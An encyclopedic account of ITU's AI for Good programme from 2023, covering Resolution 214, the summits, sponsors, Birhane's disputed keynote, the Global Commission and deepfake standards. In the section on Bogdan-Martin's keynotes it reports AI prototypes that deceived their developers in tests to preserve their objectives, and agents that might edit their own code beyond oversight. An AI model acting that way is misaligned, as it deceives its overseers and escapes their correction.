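# ITU's AI for Good programme under Doreen Bogdan-Martin, from 2023

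## What AI for Good is and what ITU's member states authorise it to do

AI for Good is a programme of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies. It began in 2017 with the aim of finding and spreading uses of artificial intelligence (AI) that serve the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN member states set for 2030. Its most visible part is an annual summit in Geneva. ITU staff also run webinars, competitions and training under the same name during the rest of the year.

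ITU, founded in 1865, has 194 member states. According to ITU's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026), it also has more than 1,000 other members, including companies, universities and regional organisations. Its work falls into three sectors. The radiocommunication sector coordinates the use of the radio spectrum and satellite orbits. The standardization sector draws up technical standards for networks and the services that run over them, and the development sector helps poorer countries get connected. Each sector has a bureau with an elected director, and an elected Secretary-General leads the whole organisation.

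Only governments can decide what ITU may do about AI, although companies and researchers can fill the programme of an AI for Good summit. Every four years, member states meet in a Plenipotentiary Conference, which adopts ITU's strategic and financial plans, elects its leaders and passes or revises the resolutions that direct its work. Companies and other non-state members may attend as observers, without a vote and with few chances to speak in the main meetings, according to the Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026). Between conferences, a Council of 48 member states governs the organisation (ITU, 2026).

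### The summit, the platform and the Secretary-General

The Swiss government convenes the summit together with ITU. Early partners included the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs technology prizes, and the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. The list of UN partners has grown. A European document from 2022 gives the number as more than 30, the member states' resolution of that year as more than 40, and ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) as over 50. These figures only count the agencies listed and don't measure how much work or money each one contributes.

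The summit lasts a few days. ITU also runs a standing programme around it, which it calls the AI for Good platform, with an almost daily series of webinars, a pitching contest for start-ups, machine-learning competitions, a youth robotics challenge and a shared testing environment with computing power, datasets and models. A matching site, the Neural Network, had over 55,000 members in more than 180 countries by March 2026, and a community for people aged 18 to 30 had over 100 local hubs. In 2025 the secretariat made an inventory of all ITU's work on AI, inside and outside the programme, and found more than 100 activities. Over 40 staff were helping to produce AI for Good's events and content.

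Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who had worked in ITU's development sector, was elected Secretary-General at the 2022 Plenipotentiary in Bucharest. Her Russian opponent, Rashid Ismailov, received 25 votes. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* (2022) attributes the margin partly to Russia's isolation over the war in Ukraine and partly to her record, which had won her support among developing countries. She took office in January 2023. She stood unopposed for a second four-year term at the next Plenipotentiary, in Doha, and won 164 of the 173 votes cast on 12 November 2026, as Pham reported in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*.

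### Resolution 214, clause by clause

The Bucharest conference also adopted ITU's Resolution 214, *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/information and communication technologies* (2022), which set the terms on which she would run the programme. It was the first Plenipotentiary resolution on AI, and AI for Good had run for its first five years without one.

Its operative part opens with two general tasks, both of which ITU should carry out "within its mandate and core competencies". One is to continue work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs" (ICTs are information and communication technologies), including studies, information-sharing and capacity building on AI that makes networks more efficient. The other is to foster networks and services on which people can deploy AI. Member states then instruct the Secretary-General:

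- to coordinate ITU's activities under the resolution;
- to focus ITU's efforts on AI towards networks robust enough to support it, and towards AI that makes networks more efficient;
- to keep working with other UN agencies so that countries benefit from "AI use cases for sustainable development", for example on the AI for Good platform and in the ITU AI Repository, a collection of practical applications;
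- to foster the sharing of information and advice, particularly for developing countries, on AI in support of telecommunications;
- to identify opportunities to cooperate with other organisations and stakeholders;
- to report on any ITU activities related to AI, every year to the Council and once to the next Plenipotentiary.

The clause that names AI for Good authorises the programme, and it is worded more loosely than the clauses around it. It is the only clause authorising substantive work that is not tied to telecommunications, so the "AI use cases" can be in medicine or farming. The words "such as through" make AI for Good one possible channel, and the clause does not require anyone to hold a summit. The partners it refers to are UN agencies, so cooperation with companies has to rest on the more general clause about stakeholders.

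The phrase "within its mandate and core competencies" sets a limit but does not define it. ITU's Constitution sets out its mandate, and governments have argued for decades over how far that mandate extends beyond telecommunications. Resolution 214 does not specify who decides doubtful cases. The duty to report is the closest thing to a check, but a weak one. In the March 2026 report, the Secretary-General invited the Council "to note the document". The secretariat had compared its activities with the relevant ITU and UN resolutions during the 2025 review, but it organised the report by type of work (solutions, skills, standards and policy) and did not match each activity with the clause that permits it.

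### What governments disagreed about in 2022

The text is loose because of the way delegates put it together. African states wanted ITU to have the widest role. According to the Internet Society's *ITU Plenipotentiary 2022 Summary Issues* (2022), they built on a draft from the 2018 Plenipotentiary and asked the Secretary-General to keep holding the AI for Good summit, create mechanisms to reduce the risks of AI and set up a repository of development projects. They also wanted the development bureau to study the economic and social effects of AI, especially on developing countries.

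Western governments wanted ITU to do less on AI. The European states set out their position through CEPT, the association of European postal and telecommunications administrations. CEPT's *Artificial Intelligence technologies in support of telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) said that AI raises many social, economic and ethical issues that lie outside ITU's mandate and that other institutions were already handling. Canada and the United States proposed in *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) that all ITU's work on AI stay within its competencies "related to telecommunications/ICTs".

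Access Partnership's *The ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference 2022* (2022) reported during the second week of talks that studying AI's effects on economies and societies had become a sticking point, because other international bodies were already doing it. The adopted text left out the African proposals for impact studies and risk mechanisms, as well as the order to hold the summit. But it also left out the Europeans' sentence about issues outside the mandate, and cut the North American limit to a short phrase at the start of the two general tasks. Canada and the United States, the governments most anxious to keep ITU to telecommunications, had drafted the clause on AI for Good almost word for word as it now stands, and it is the only clause that lets ITU work on AI for other purposes.

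Global Partners Digital, a digital-rights group that attended, expected the resolution to have modest results, mostly guidance documents and toolkits, and not to change ITU's mandate. It warned that some states might later use the text to expand ITU's work on AI, as had happened with the internet of things. It also warned that ITU's sectors would probably pass their own AI resolutions, which they did at the standardization assembly in New Delhi in 2024 and the development conference in Baku in 2025.

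### Four activities tested against the text

Member states most clearly authorise ITU to work on AI that runs networks. Study groups in the standardization sector are developing standards for AI that balances traffic loads and helps operators manage their networks. Both general tasks cover this work, as does the instruction to focus on efficiency. Even the narrowest of the 2022 drafts would have allowed it.

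Suppose next that ITU helps to build a model that forecasts harvests. The model would not make a network more efficient, and it is "related to telecommunications" only weakly, in that a farmer might receive the forecast by phone. Its support comes from the AI for Good clause, which calls for work with other UN agencies. In the preamble, member states also acknowledge the role of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in digital agriculture. ITU's existing AI advisory service for smallholders in Lesotho fits the clause well because FAO is a partner. The clause would give much less support to a forecasting project that ITU ran alone or with only a company as its partner.

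ITU's authority to work on standards against deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or sound made with AI, is less direct. ITU does this work with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission, and the collaboration has published two papers on standards for detection. The word "standards" appears only in the preamble of Resolution 214, in a passage about what other organisations do, and not in any operative clause. The resolution arguably still covers the work, because member states told the three bureau directors to keep supporting their sectors' work on AI for telecommunications, ITU already writes image-coding standards with the same two bodies, and the cooperation clause covers joint work. The weakness in this argument is that a detection standard is meant to protect viewers and does little for the network that carries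 the video. The 2024 resolution on AI standards may provide a stronger basis.

The member states' authorisation is weakest for hosting a debate on AI governance, which ITU has done at the summit since 2024. Resolution 214 does not contain the word "governance". Its clause on sharing information includes "opportunities and challenges", but only those of AI in support of telecommunications. That would cover a session for telecoms regulators on AI in mobile networks. A session on rules for the most powerful AI models has to rely on the AI for Good clause, on the argument that countries cannot realise the benefits of AI without governing it. ITU has a separate mandate from the General Assembly for the UN's own Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

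### How wide ITU's remit should be

The Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for an open internet, accepts ITU studies of AI if they keep to ITU's technical remit and do not duplicate work elsewhere. It wants these limits because only governments vote at ITU, whereas anyone may take part in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's protocols, and anyone may read and use the results without paying. The Internet Society is the institutional home of that task force, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the difference in openness is real. The argument is stronger against ITU standards for AI than against a summit where companies and campaigners can speak.

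Business groups also worry about regulation. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB, 2022) feared that a loosely defined AI programme at ITU could "stifle innovation", and it thanked American negotiators for keeping the resolution close to telecommunications. European governments hold a milder version of the narrow view. In *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026*, the Council of the EU (2026) asked ITU to stay within its mandate and avoid duplication, and praised the AI for Good summits as an example of work with other UN agencies.

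The case for a wider remit comes mostly from developing countries and is about access. Much of the early international work on AI policy took place in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich states. Nearly every country has a seat and a vote in ITU, and its development sector exists to help those with the fewest experts. Egypt proposed that sector's 2025 resolution on AI, which centres on technical assistance and training. Agreement took more than ten days and 12 formal sessions, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. APT's *New Res (AI)* records that Asia-Pacific states, led by China with help from India, Malaysia and Iran, have proposed ITU standards for AI safety and trustworthiness. Even they added "in telecommunications/ICTs" to their proposal's title, a sign that the qualifier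 from 2022 is now firmly established.

Funding decisions may settle part of the argument. In March 2026 the secretariat told the Council that its AI work was outgrowing its resources and asked for more funding. Three months later, EU ministers wanted zero nominal growth in the unit ITU uses to calculate member states' contributions. By holding down contributions, a government can keep AI for Good small even if it has no objection to the programme in principle.

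### What the Doha conference decided

The Plenipotentiary met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026 and had six proposals on Resolution 214 to consider. Anthony Rutkowski, a consultant, had described them a week earlier in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*. He considered five of them modest: those from the African states, the European administrations, Australia and the Arab states, and a joint proposal from China, India and Viet Nam. The sixth, from the United States, sought to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in the resolution, delete references to shared concerns and prohibit ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. In 2022 American negotiators had been satisfied with general wording that confined ITU to telecommunications. An express prohibition would have left the summit's governance debates without a basis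 in Resolution 214.

Of the 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the conference's collected decisions. ITU's summary of the outcome, carried in Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026), has one item on AI policy. Governments agreed to promote "the secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", to support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient ICTs, and to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) called this an expansion of ITU's work on AI.

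It is not yet public whether or how delegates revised Resolution 214. ITU posted the provisional Final Acts on 27 November, but only authorised users of its website can open them, as CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* noted. ITU's press summary mentions security, interoperability and international AI standards, all absent from the operative clauses of 2022, so governments probably adopted new language on AI, in Resolution 214 or in another text. The summary also uses "AI" throughout, which suggests that the American proposal to change the term failed, though a press summary is weak evidence for the wording of a resolution. It does not mention whether ITU may continue to host debates about AI governance.

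## How the Geneva summits work: speakers, sponsors and robots

ITU and the Swiss government put on the annual summit with support from sponsors, who include companies, research institutes and government ministries.

### Who pays

ITU ranks its sponsors in tiers, with Diamond at the top. ITU (2023) listed the company Immersion4 and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, as the Diamond sponsors of the 2023 summit. A data institute at Monash University and ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, were Gold sponsors. The electronics company Rohde & Schwarz and the robot maker KUKA were "networking" sponsors.

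Better-known sponsors have since joined the top tiers. ITU's *AI agents for good?* (2025) lists Microsoft as the only Diamond sponsor in February 2025 and ministries of the South Korean and Japanese governments as the two Gold sponsors. ITU's (2026) list for the next summit had six Diamond sponsors: Microsoft, the Technology Innovation Institute, Deloitte, China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom. Amazon Web Services, ZTE and the law firm DLA Piper joined the two ministries in the Gold tier, and Google, TikTok, IBM, Huawei and Cisco were among the networking and session partners. Neither list shows what a Diamond sponsor pays or how much of the summit's cost sponsors cover.

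Sponsors also appear on the programme. ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit 2023 Snapshot report* (2023) lists six talks in a Leaders Lounge for holders of a special pass, three of them with Monash, ZTE and Immersion4. The featured speakers of 2026 included executives from Microsoft, Amazon, Deloitte and the Technology Innovation Institute. This does not prove that sponsorship buys a speaking slot. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, was a featured speaker in 2025 too, although Amazon was not among the sponsors ITU had announced that February.

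### Who speaks and who may attend

ITU's organisers invite the speakers and take advice from a panel called the Brain Trust. According to ITU's *AI for Good Brain Trust*, the panel's members come from industry, UN agencies, governments, universities, civil society, the media and the arts, and they help to find and shape sessions. One member is Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant, whose executives were among the announced speakers in 2023 and 2025. The panel only assists, so the organisers appear to make the final choice.

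Until 2025 anyone could attend free if there was room. ITU introduced a participation fee in 2026. Member states, UN agencies, civil society organisations and people under 18 still get in free, and companies and universities that belong to ITU get a discount. Some parts of the summit have never been open to everyone. In 2023 more than 60 ambassadors met at an invitation-only round table on managing a future with AI, and more than 30 senior UN representatives met at another.

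### What is on the floor

The exhibition has grown from a show of robots into something closer to a trade fair. In 2023 visitors could see more than 50 robots, along with drones and a start-up contest won by a company that uses AI to read ultrasound images. The 2024 exhibits concentrated on disability, according to ITU's *AI for Good Global Summit Snapshot 2024* (2024). Charlotte Fairbank, a paralympic tennis player with complete paraplegia, walked in a motorised exoskeleton made by the French company Wandercraft. Luís Oliveira, a patient with locked-in syndrome, addressed the audience through a headband that turned electrical signals from his body into speech in a copy of his own voice. By 2025 the exhibition covered 20,000 square metres and had more than 100 live demonstrations. ITU promised more than 200 for 2026.

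| Year | Dates | Venue | Attendance in person | Main themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6–7 July | International Conference Centre Geneva | 2,500 | Generative AI; humans working with machines |
| 2024 | 30–31 May | Geneva, before the move to Palexpo | Over 5,000, from 147 countries | AI's promise and risks; accessibility |
| 2025 | 8–11 July | Palexpo | Over 11,000, from 169 countries, including the WSIS event | AI agents |
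| 2026 | 7–10 July | Palexpo | Over 12,000, from 177 countries, including the WSIS event | AI agents; national AI strategies |

The last two attendance figures are not comparable with the first two. In 2025 the summit ran alongside a high-level meeting of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), the UN's older process on digital development, and ITU (2025) gave one total for both. ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) also gave a combined total, for a week that included the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance as well. The summit has probably grown, since it now fills a larger venue for twice as many days, but these totals don't show whether its own attendance doubled between 2024 and 2025.

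### The robot press conference of 2023

On 7 July 2023, the second day of that year's summit, ITU held what it billed as the world's first press conference with humanoid social robots. Nine machines sat or stood beside their makers:

- Sophia, from Hanson Robotics, which the UN Development Programme had named its first robot "Innovation Ambassador";
- Grace, a healthcare robot in a nurse's uniform, from SingularityNET;
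- Ameca, from Engineered Arts;
- Ai-Da, a robot artist, from Aidan Meller;
- Desdemona, a robot singer with the Jam Galaxy Band;
- Nadine, from the University of Geneva;
- Geminoid, from the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro;
- 4NE-1, from Neura Robotics;
- Beonmi, from Beyond Imagination.

The moderator, Chris Cartwright, told reporters the purpose was to show the capabilities "and perhaps the limitations" of current robotics and how robotics might support the SDGs, according to the UN's *ITU / HUMANOID ROBOT PRESSER* (2023).

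The reporters asked about the fears that ChatGPT had raised over the previous months. On jobs, Grace said it would work alongside humans and would not replace any existing jobs. When a reporter asked about a possible rebellion, Ameca replied, "I'm not sure why you would think that". It also called its creator "nothing but kind" and said it was very happy with its situation, according to DW's *Robots reassure humans at first AI press conference* (2023).

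Asked about leadership, Sophia first said that humanoid robots could lead with "a greater level of efficiency and effectiveness than human leaders", because they lacked human biases and emotions and could process data quickly. A human member of the panel objected that Sophia's data came entirely from humans and would contain some of their biases. Sophia then gave a more conciliatory answer about an "effective synergy" between humans and AI. In The National's version, however, this answer still described AI as contributing "unbiased data", which did not address the objection.

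Ai-Da favoured regulation, echoing a speech that the historian Yuval Noah Harari had given at the summit, while Desdemona said, "I don't believe in limitations, only opportunities". Some replies were delayed, which the organisers blamed on the internet connection rather than the robots. The National reported that the replies were sometimes inconsistent.

ITU called the robots "AI-enabled" but did not explain, in its press invitation or its record of the event, how they produced their answers. A language model may have generated the answers on the spot, the makers may have written them beforehand, or an operator may have supplied them during the event. The nine teams may have used different methods. DW reported that the robots responded in real time. If the organisers were right about the internet connection, at least some of the robots relied on a computer or a person elsewhere. Such a computer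 could have been running either a language model or software that picks from prepared answers.

So the answers are not evidence of what robots want or intend. They were publicity if the makers wrote them, and if a language model generated them, they were typical of what people write about robots, shaped by the makers' instructions. Either way, Ameca's contentment does not show that it has feelings, and Sophia's confidence does not show that robots would govern well. Reporters could judge how lifelike the faces and voices were, how long the delays were and whether the replies fitted the questions. Even that was weak evidence about AI, because the reporters did not know how much human help the machines had.

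The press conference was a success as publicity. By ITU's count, more than 250 publications mentioned the summit within a week, and the video of the press conference had 354,000 views on YouTube within two weeks. ITU also claimed a "cumulative reach" of over two billion for the summit's media coverage. Such figures usually add up every outlet's audience, so they count many people repeatedly and include many who never saw the story. *AI for Good Global Summit Closing Remarks* (Bogdan-Martin, 2023) lists the press conference among the hopeful things the summit had shown, alongside AI that helps farmers adapt to climate change.

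Abeba Birhane, an AI ethics researcher who spoke at the 2025 summit, complained that the event was given over to "displaying and promoting commercial products and parading robots". Her complaint also fits the 2023 press conference, where makers exhibited their own products under the UN's name and most questions were about robots in general. The objection is weaker because the robots did not crowd out everything else. The 2023 programme also had talks on cheap farm robots for smallholders and on machines to assist older adults.

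### Birhane's keynote

Birhane founded and leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. ITU had invited her to give a keynote on 8 July 2025, titled "AI for social good: the new face of technosolutionism". Technosolutionism is the belief that technology can fix social problems. Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]* recounts that she had sent the abstract more than a month ahead and the slides a week ahead. About two hours before the talk, the organisers told her to either change its content or replace it with an informal conversation without slides.

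They then went through the slides with her one by one. She removed every mention of Gaza, Palestine and Israel and changed "genocide" to "war crimes". She also took out a slide about Meta's use of illegally shared files as data, according to her interview in *AI for good, with caveats* (Goudarzi, 2025). The last dispute was over a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" and carried the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. The organisers wanted her to remove it or add hundreds of other logos so that it did not single out those five companies. She refused, and they told her to withdraw. About ten minutes later they changed their minds, and she gave the talk with the slide included. She suspects they gave way because they had heard another speaker suggest that she talk to *The New York Times*.

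Birhane's keynote was still critical after the cuts. According to Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025), she argued that some products sold as AI had depended on hidden human labour, and that algorithms that allocate welfare consistently harm marginalised people. The first five or six minutes are missing from the video of the keynote, and she says the organisers gave no reason. She published the original slides next to the cut ones and later gave the full talk at MozFest.

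ITU responded that every speaker was free to give "personal viewpoints" on technology's role in society, Coda Story reported. It did not deny demanding the cuts. Birhane told Coda Story that ITU had not contacted her afterwards or apologised. She is the only source for the details of the negotiation, but the two sets of slides and the lack of a denial make it hard to doubt that ITU demanded substantial cuts.

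ITU's motive is less clear. Birhane believes that it was protecting the industry. Two of the five companies on the disputed slide, Microsoft and Cisco, were on the 2025 list of sponsors and partners, and the proposal to dilute the logos makes sense only as a way of sparing particular companies. But Israel and Palestine were not sponsors, and a UN agency that answers to 194 governments has other reasons to keep accusations of genocide off its stage. ITU may have acted for both reasons.

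Birhane also used the event's website to count the speakers on the summit's main stage. Of 82 speakers, 37 came from industry, five from academia and three from civil society organisations, while the other 37 had other affiliations. This is good evidence that companies had far more places on that stage than universities and campaigners did, but it does not show why ITU chose these people or what they said. The figures also depend on how one classifies people with two jobs. ITU's *Featured speakers and demos at the AI for Good Global Summit 2025* (2025), for example, introduced Birhane as a fellow of the Mozilla Foundation, not as an academic. Still, reclassifying a few such speakers would not close the gap between 37 and eight. The count cannot support her view that the summit has lost its original purpose, because it covers one stage in one year and that claim would require the same count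 for earlier years.

She also overstated the point in a later interview with the podcast Computer Says Maybe, when she said that all the summit's sponsors were big tech corporations. The 2025 list included two government ministries, a health charity and an academy of humanitarian law.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

A year after Birhane's keynote, ITU set up the AI for Good Global Commission, in which companies have a larger share of the seats than they had on the main stage. The commission first met at the summit on 8 July 2026. Its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, President of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair, and ITU provides the secretariat. The commission is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which ITU runs with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

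The Commission has a broad remit but little power. Its members meet once a year at the summit and issue calls to action and "concrete initiatives" on public trust in AI, access to it, and its use against global problems. The Commission's *Strategic Overview* also raises less comfortable questions, including what happens when a few owners control most of the computing power and data. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) expressed doubt that such a group could agree on concrete goals when governments differ so widely over regulation, and suggested it might do best at bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people without internet access.

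Salesforce's *Global leaders launch AI for Good Global Commission* (2026) names 44 founding members. By the affiliations listed, 27 come from companies, including the heads of Amazon, Nvidia, Pfizer and Vodafone, and one more runs GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. Eight are presidents or ministers, and six represent intergovernmental bodies. The remaining two, Jesper Brodin of The B Team and Father Eric Salobir of the Human Technology Foundation, come from non-profits. None is listed with a university. Companies hold 61% of the seats, compared with 45% of the places on the main stage in Birhane's count.

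During the week of the summit, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) published its *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), a protest signed by more than 45 organisations and experts, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and the Association for Progressive Communications. They praised ITU's record of bringing civil society into digital policy through WSIS and said the Commission was hard to reconcile with that record. They asked for independent civil society and academic participation in the Commission, regular channels for outside expertise, and an explanation of how the Commission relates to the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel on AI.

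The membership of the AI for Good Global Commission is better evidence for Birhane's criticism than her own count, because members of a standing body are chosen deliberately, while a speakers' list depends partly on who accepts an invitation and who is free that week. There is a reasonable case for including many executives, since they can commit money and equipment. allAfrica's *Success of New Commission On AI Depends On Public, Private Cooperation* (2026) reported that Kagame told the first meeting the Commission's success would depend on public and private cooperation. The case for including executives is strong for building data centres in poor countries. It is much weaker for the Commission's work on trust, which includes examining how much intervention responsible AI needs, because many members run companies that would be subject to that intervention. The Commission has since said on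 its website that new commissioners will join and widen the range of stakeholders.

### How Bogdan-Martin describes the dangers

Bogdan-Martin gives a keynote at each summit, and over four years she has come to speak more directly about people losing control of AI. In 2023 she described two possible futures. In one, unchecked advances in AI led to social unrest, geopolitical instability and economic disparity, The National reported. In the other, people put "the right guardrails" in place and AI lived up to its promise.

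In *AI for Good Global Summit 2024*, Bogdan-Martin (2024) warned of more immediate dangers: deepfakes and disinformation in a year of many elections, and harm to young people's mental health and to cybersecurity. She spent more time on the 2.6 billion people who were offline. She said that generative AI had brought the world "one step closer to human-level AI" and that many people felt the genie was out of the bottle, but she used the genie to introduce three wishes: more AI for the SDGs, wider access to innovation, and safe systems.

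Bogdan-Martin brought loss of control into her keynote in 2025. She said the biggest risk was the rush to embed AI everywhere without understanding the consequences, rather than AI eliminating the human race, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *We are the AI Generation* (2025). Her examples were people who mistake a model's words for meaning, become dependent on it or hand it important decisions. But she then described prototypes that had deceived their own developers in tests to preserve their objectives, and called this "a chilling reminder" of the stakes if people build systems "that we can't fully control". She said that leaving the most vulnerable further behind was what kept her up at night.

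By 2026, the main theme was control of AI. Bogdan-Martin (2026), in *Together for AI for Good*, said that AI agents might soon edit their own code and build other agents with little or no human oversight. She added that some say the next system people build might be "the last one we are ever able to control", but did not say whether she shared that fear. She also raised inequality again, this time with a medical example. A pregnant woman who asks a chatbot in English about swollen legs would probably get a warning about pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication, while one who asks in Kiswahili might hear that she need not worry.

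Bogdan-Martin's answer to the problem of control was human agency, by which she meant that people should decide whether, when and how AI acts for them. The practical measures she named were training, policies that protect people, and standards that would give AI agents verifiable identities, so that a hospital or bank could tell which agent it was dealing with. A verifiable identity helps to establish who is responsible for an agent but does not control what the agent does. She also said that technology has agency only "if and when we humans decide to give it", which is hard to reconcile with her example from the year before, since no developer had decided that the prototypes should deceive them.

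## Standards and training courses

Between summits, ITU's main work on AI is writing technical standards and organising training. ITU calls its standards Recommendations because companies and countries don't have to follow them unless a government writes one into law.

### From an idea to a Recommendation

A subject that is new to ITU can go through four steps:

1. ITU sets up a focus group, a temporary group that people outside ITU's membership may join. The group agrees on terms, collects use cases and looks for gaps, then hands its material to a study group. Many Recommendations skip this step.
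2. A study group of ITU members drafts the text. Every four years a World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly sets the study groups' subjects. Companies can propose new items, as governments can.
3. Members approve the text. For subjects that touch on policy or regulation, the study group first "determines" that a draft is ready, ITU consults the member states, and a later meeting decides. On a faster route for technical subjects, the group "consents" to a draft and ITU opens a last call for comments.
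4. Companies and governments decide whether to use it.

ITU's X.509 standard sets the format of the digital certificates that browsers use to check a website's identity. No treaty requires software makers to use it, but they adopted it widely because they needed a common format.

ITU's *Executive Summary* (2026) reports that 410 participants from 54 countries attended a June 2026 meeting of Study Group 17, which handles security. The group approved ten new or revised Recommendations by the slower route, determined 21 texts for a later decision and sent seven to last call. It also accepted 71 of 78 proposals for new work and dropped two older items. It did not approve a guideline on digital watermarking.

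Because ITU works by consensus, a determined objector can stall a draft. Study groups also disagree over which of them should handle a subject. In 2024 the assembly told three of them to coordinate their work on "trust" and "trustworthiness", according to the Internet Society's *ITU World Telecommunication Standardization Assembly 2024 (WTSA-24)* (2024). In January 2026 ITU still listed that task as in progress. The assembly also left the approval rules unchanged, despite proposals from three regional groups, and postponed any revision until 2028.

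### Who writes the drafts

Members sent 221 written contributions to the June 2026 meeting. South Korea accounted for 78.3 of them and China for 72.6, together more than two-thirds. The fractions presumably come from papers with backers in several countries. Britain had 18.5, all of Africa 8.3 and the United States one. The small American share could limit how widely companies adopt the results, since many leading AI developers are American.

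These figures are broken down by country, so they don't show how much companies wrote. Other documents show companies in influential positions. In May 2025 China Telecom, ZTE and China's industry ministry jointly submitted a proposal to ITU, *Coordinated implementation of WTSA Resolution 101 on AI technologies* (2025), on how it should carry out its new resolution on AI standards. China Telecom and ZTE have also sponsored the AI for Good summit.

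In ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025), Seizo Onoe, who directs ITU's standardization bureau, defends the process, writing that all participants' voices are heard and that members take every step by consensus. Consensus protects a small delegation that attends the meeting and has read the draft, but it does much less for a country with no experts to write one. When a group accepts 91% of proposals for new work, the members who write proposals largely decide what it works on. The 2024 assembly supported mentoring, training and fellowships for developing countries, a sensible but slow remedy.

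### Authenticating images, video and sound

ITU's work on deepfakes has so far produced more surveys and drafts than finished standards. The two main ways to check whether a video is genuine are to use software that looks for signs of manipulation and to attach a record to the file of who made it and how it has changed. Detection software struggles to keep up with new generators, and people can strip out the record. Many organisations have written specifications for parts of the problem, but a record is of little use if the viewer's software can't read it.

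ITU, ISO and IEC announced the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration at the 2024 summit. Security World Market's *Underscoring the power of standards in AI governance* lists Adobe, Microsoft and Shutterstock among the participants, along with the human rights organisation Witness, a Chinese research institute and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group.

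The collaboration released two papers in July 2025. In the technical one, the World Standards Cooperation (2025), the partnership of ITU, ISO and IEC, goes through more than 30 standards and specifications and shows which kinds of media each one supports. Biometric Update's *UN initiative unites standards bodies to tackle global deepfake threat* gives the five groups into which the paper sorts them:

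- content provenance, or records of a file's origin and later changes;
- trust and authenticity, which covers ways to check that a file and its records are genuine;
- asset identifiers, which are lasting codes for individual works;
- rights declarations, which state what others may do with a work;
- watermarking, which hides a signal in the content itself.

The other paper, also from the World Standards Cooperation (2025), explains to policymakers and regulators how they can approach synthetic media through prevention, detection and response. According to ITU's *Building trust in AI-generated media*, the collaboration has since issued an updated technical paper and a policy paper on how laws on generative AI are developing in different regions.

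None of these papers is a standard that manufacturers could build to or laboratories could test against. The 2025 technical paper includes two ITU items, a framework for authenticating multimedia content and criteria for assessing services that detect faked video. Both still had working names, H.MMAUTH and H.VADS, which ITU replaces with numbers as a draft nears approval. The watermarking guideline that failed in June 2026 would have covered another part of the problem. At the same meeting, Study Group 17 only began work on a method for evaluating deepfake detectors. For now, a newsroom that wants to label its pictures has to rely mostly on specifications from other bodies, such as the International Press Telecommunications Council's photo metadata standard, which the technical paper also covers.

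### The New Delhi resolution on AI standards

The 2024 assembly in New Delhi adopted the standardization sector's first resolution on AI. ITU's *Resolution 101* (2024) instructs the study groups to keep applying AI to telecommunications in their Recommendations, on subjects such as network management, energy use, reliability and security, and to review those Recommendations as the technology changes. It also instructs the bureau's director to share information and give developing countries technical guidance.

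ITU's *New global agreements on AI, metaverse and sustainability* (2024) summarised this as a decision to prioritise "responsible, safe, and inclusive AI". None of those adjectives appears in the operative clauses. As in Resolution 214, almost every task concerns AI in telecommunications or ICTs. The main exception is the clause on support for the AI for Good platform. The resolution therefore provides only a slightly stronger basis for work on deepfakes. It lists security, services and applications as subjects, but only as part of applying AI to telecommunications.

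### Overlap with other standards bodies

Members acknowledged in the same resolution that many other bodies were writing AI standards. ISO and IEC have had a joint subcommittee on AI since 2017. IEEE (2025), a professional association of engineers, counts more than 100 AI-related standards of its own. ANSI's *ASCET Report Explores the Current Landscape of AI Standards* (2026), a summary of an American survey of the field, gives two examples of influential work: the ISO/IEC subcommittee and a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST. ITU is not one of the examples, but the survey was meant to advance American leadership, so it is an imperfect guide to ITU's standing elsewhere.

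ITU responds to the charge of duplication by saying that it coordinates with other bodies. It writes some standards jointly with ISO and IEC, and at the 2025 summit it launched the AI Standards Exchange Database with them and other organizations. The UN's Advisory Body on AI proposed a standards exchange, and the Global Digital Compact later included the idea. The database had over 700 entries at its launch, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*, and more than 870 by mid-2026, according to ITU's *AI Standards Exchange Database*. The entries include drafts and technical reports as well as finished standards, and users can sort them by industry and by the human activity that the AI automates.

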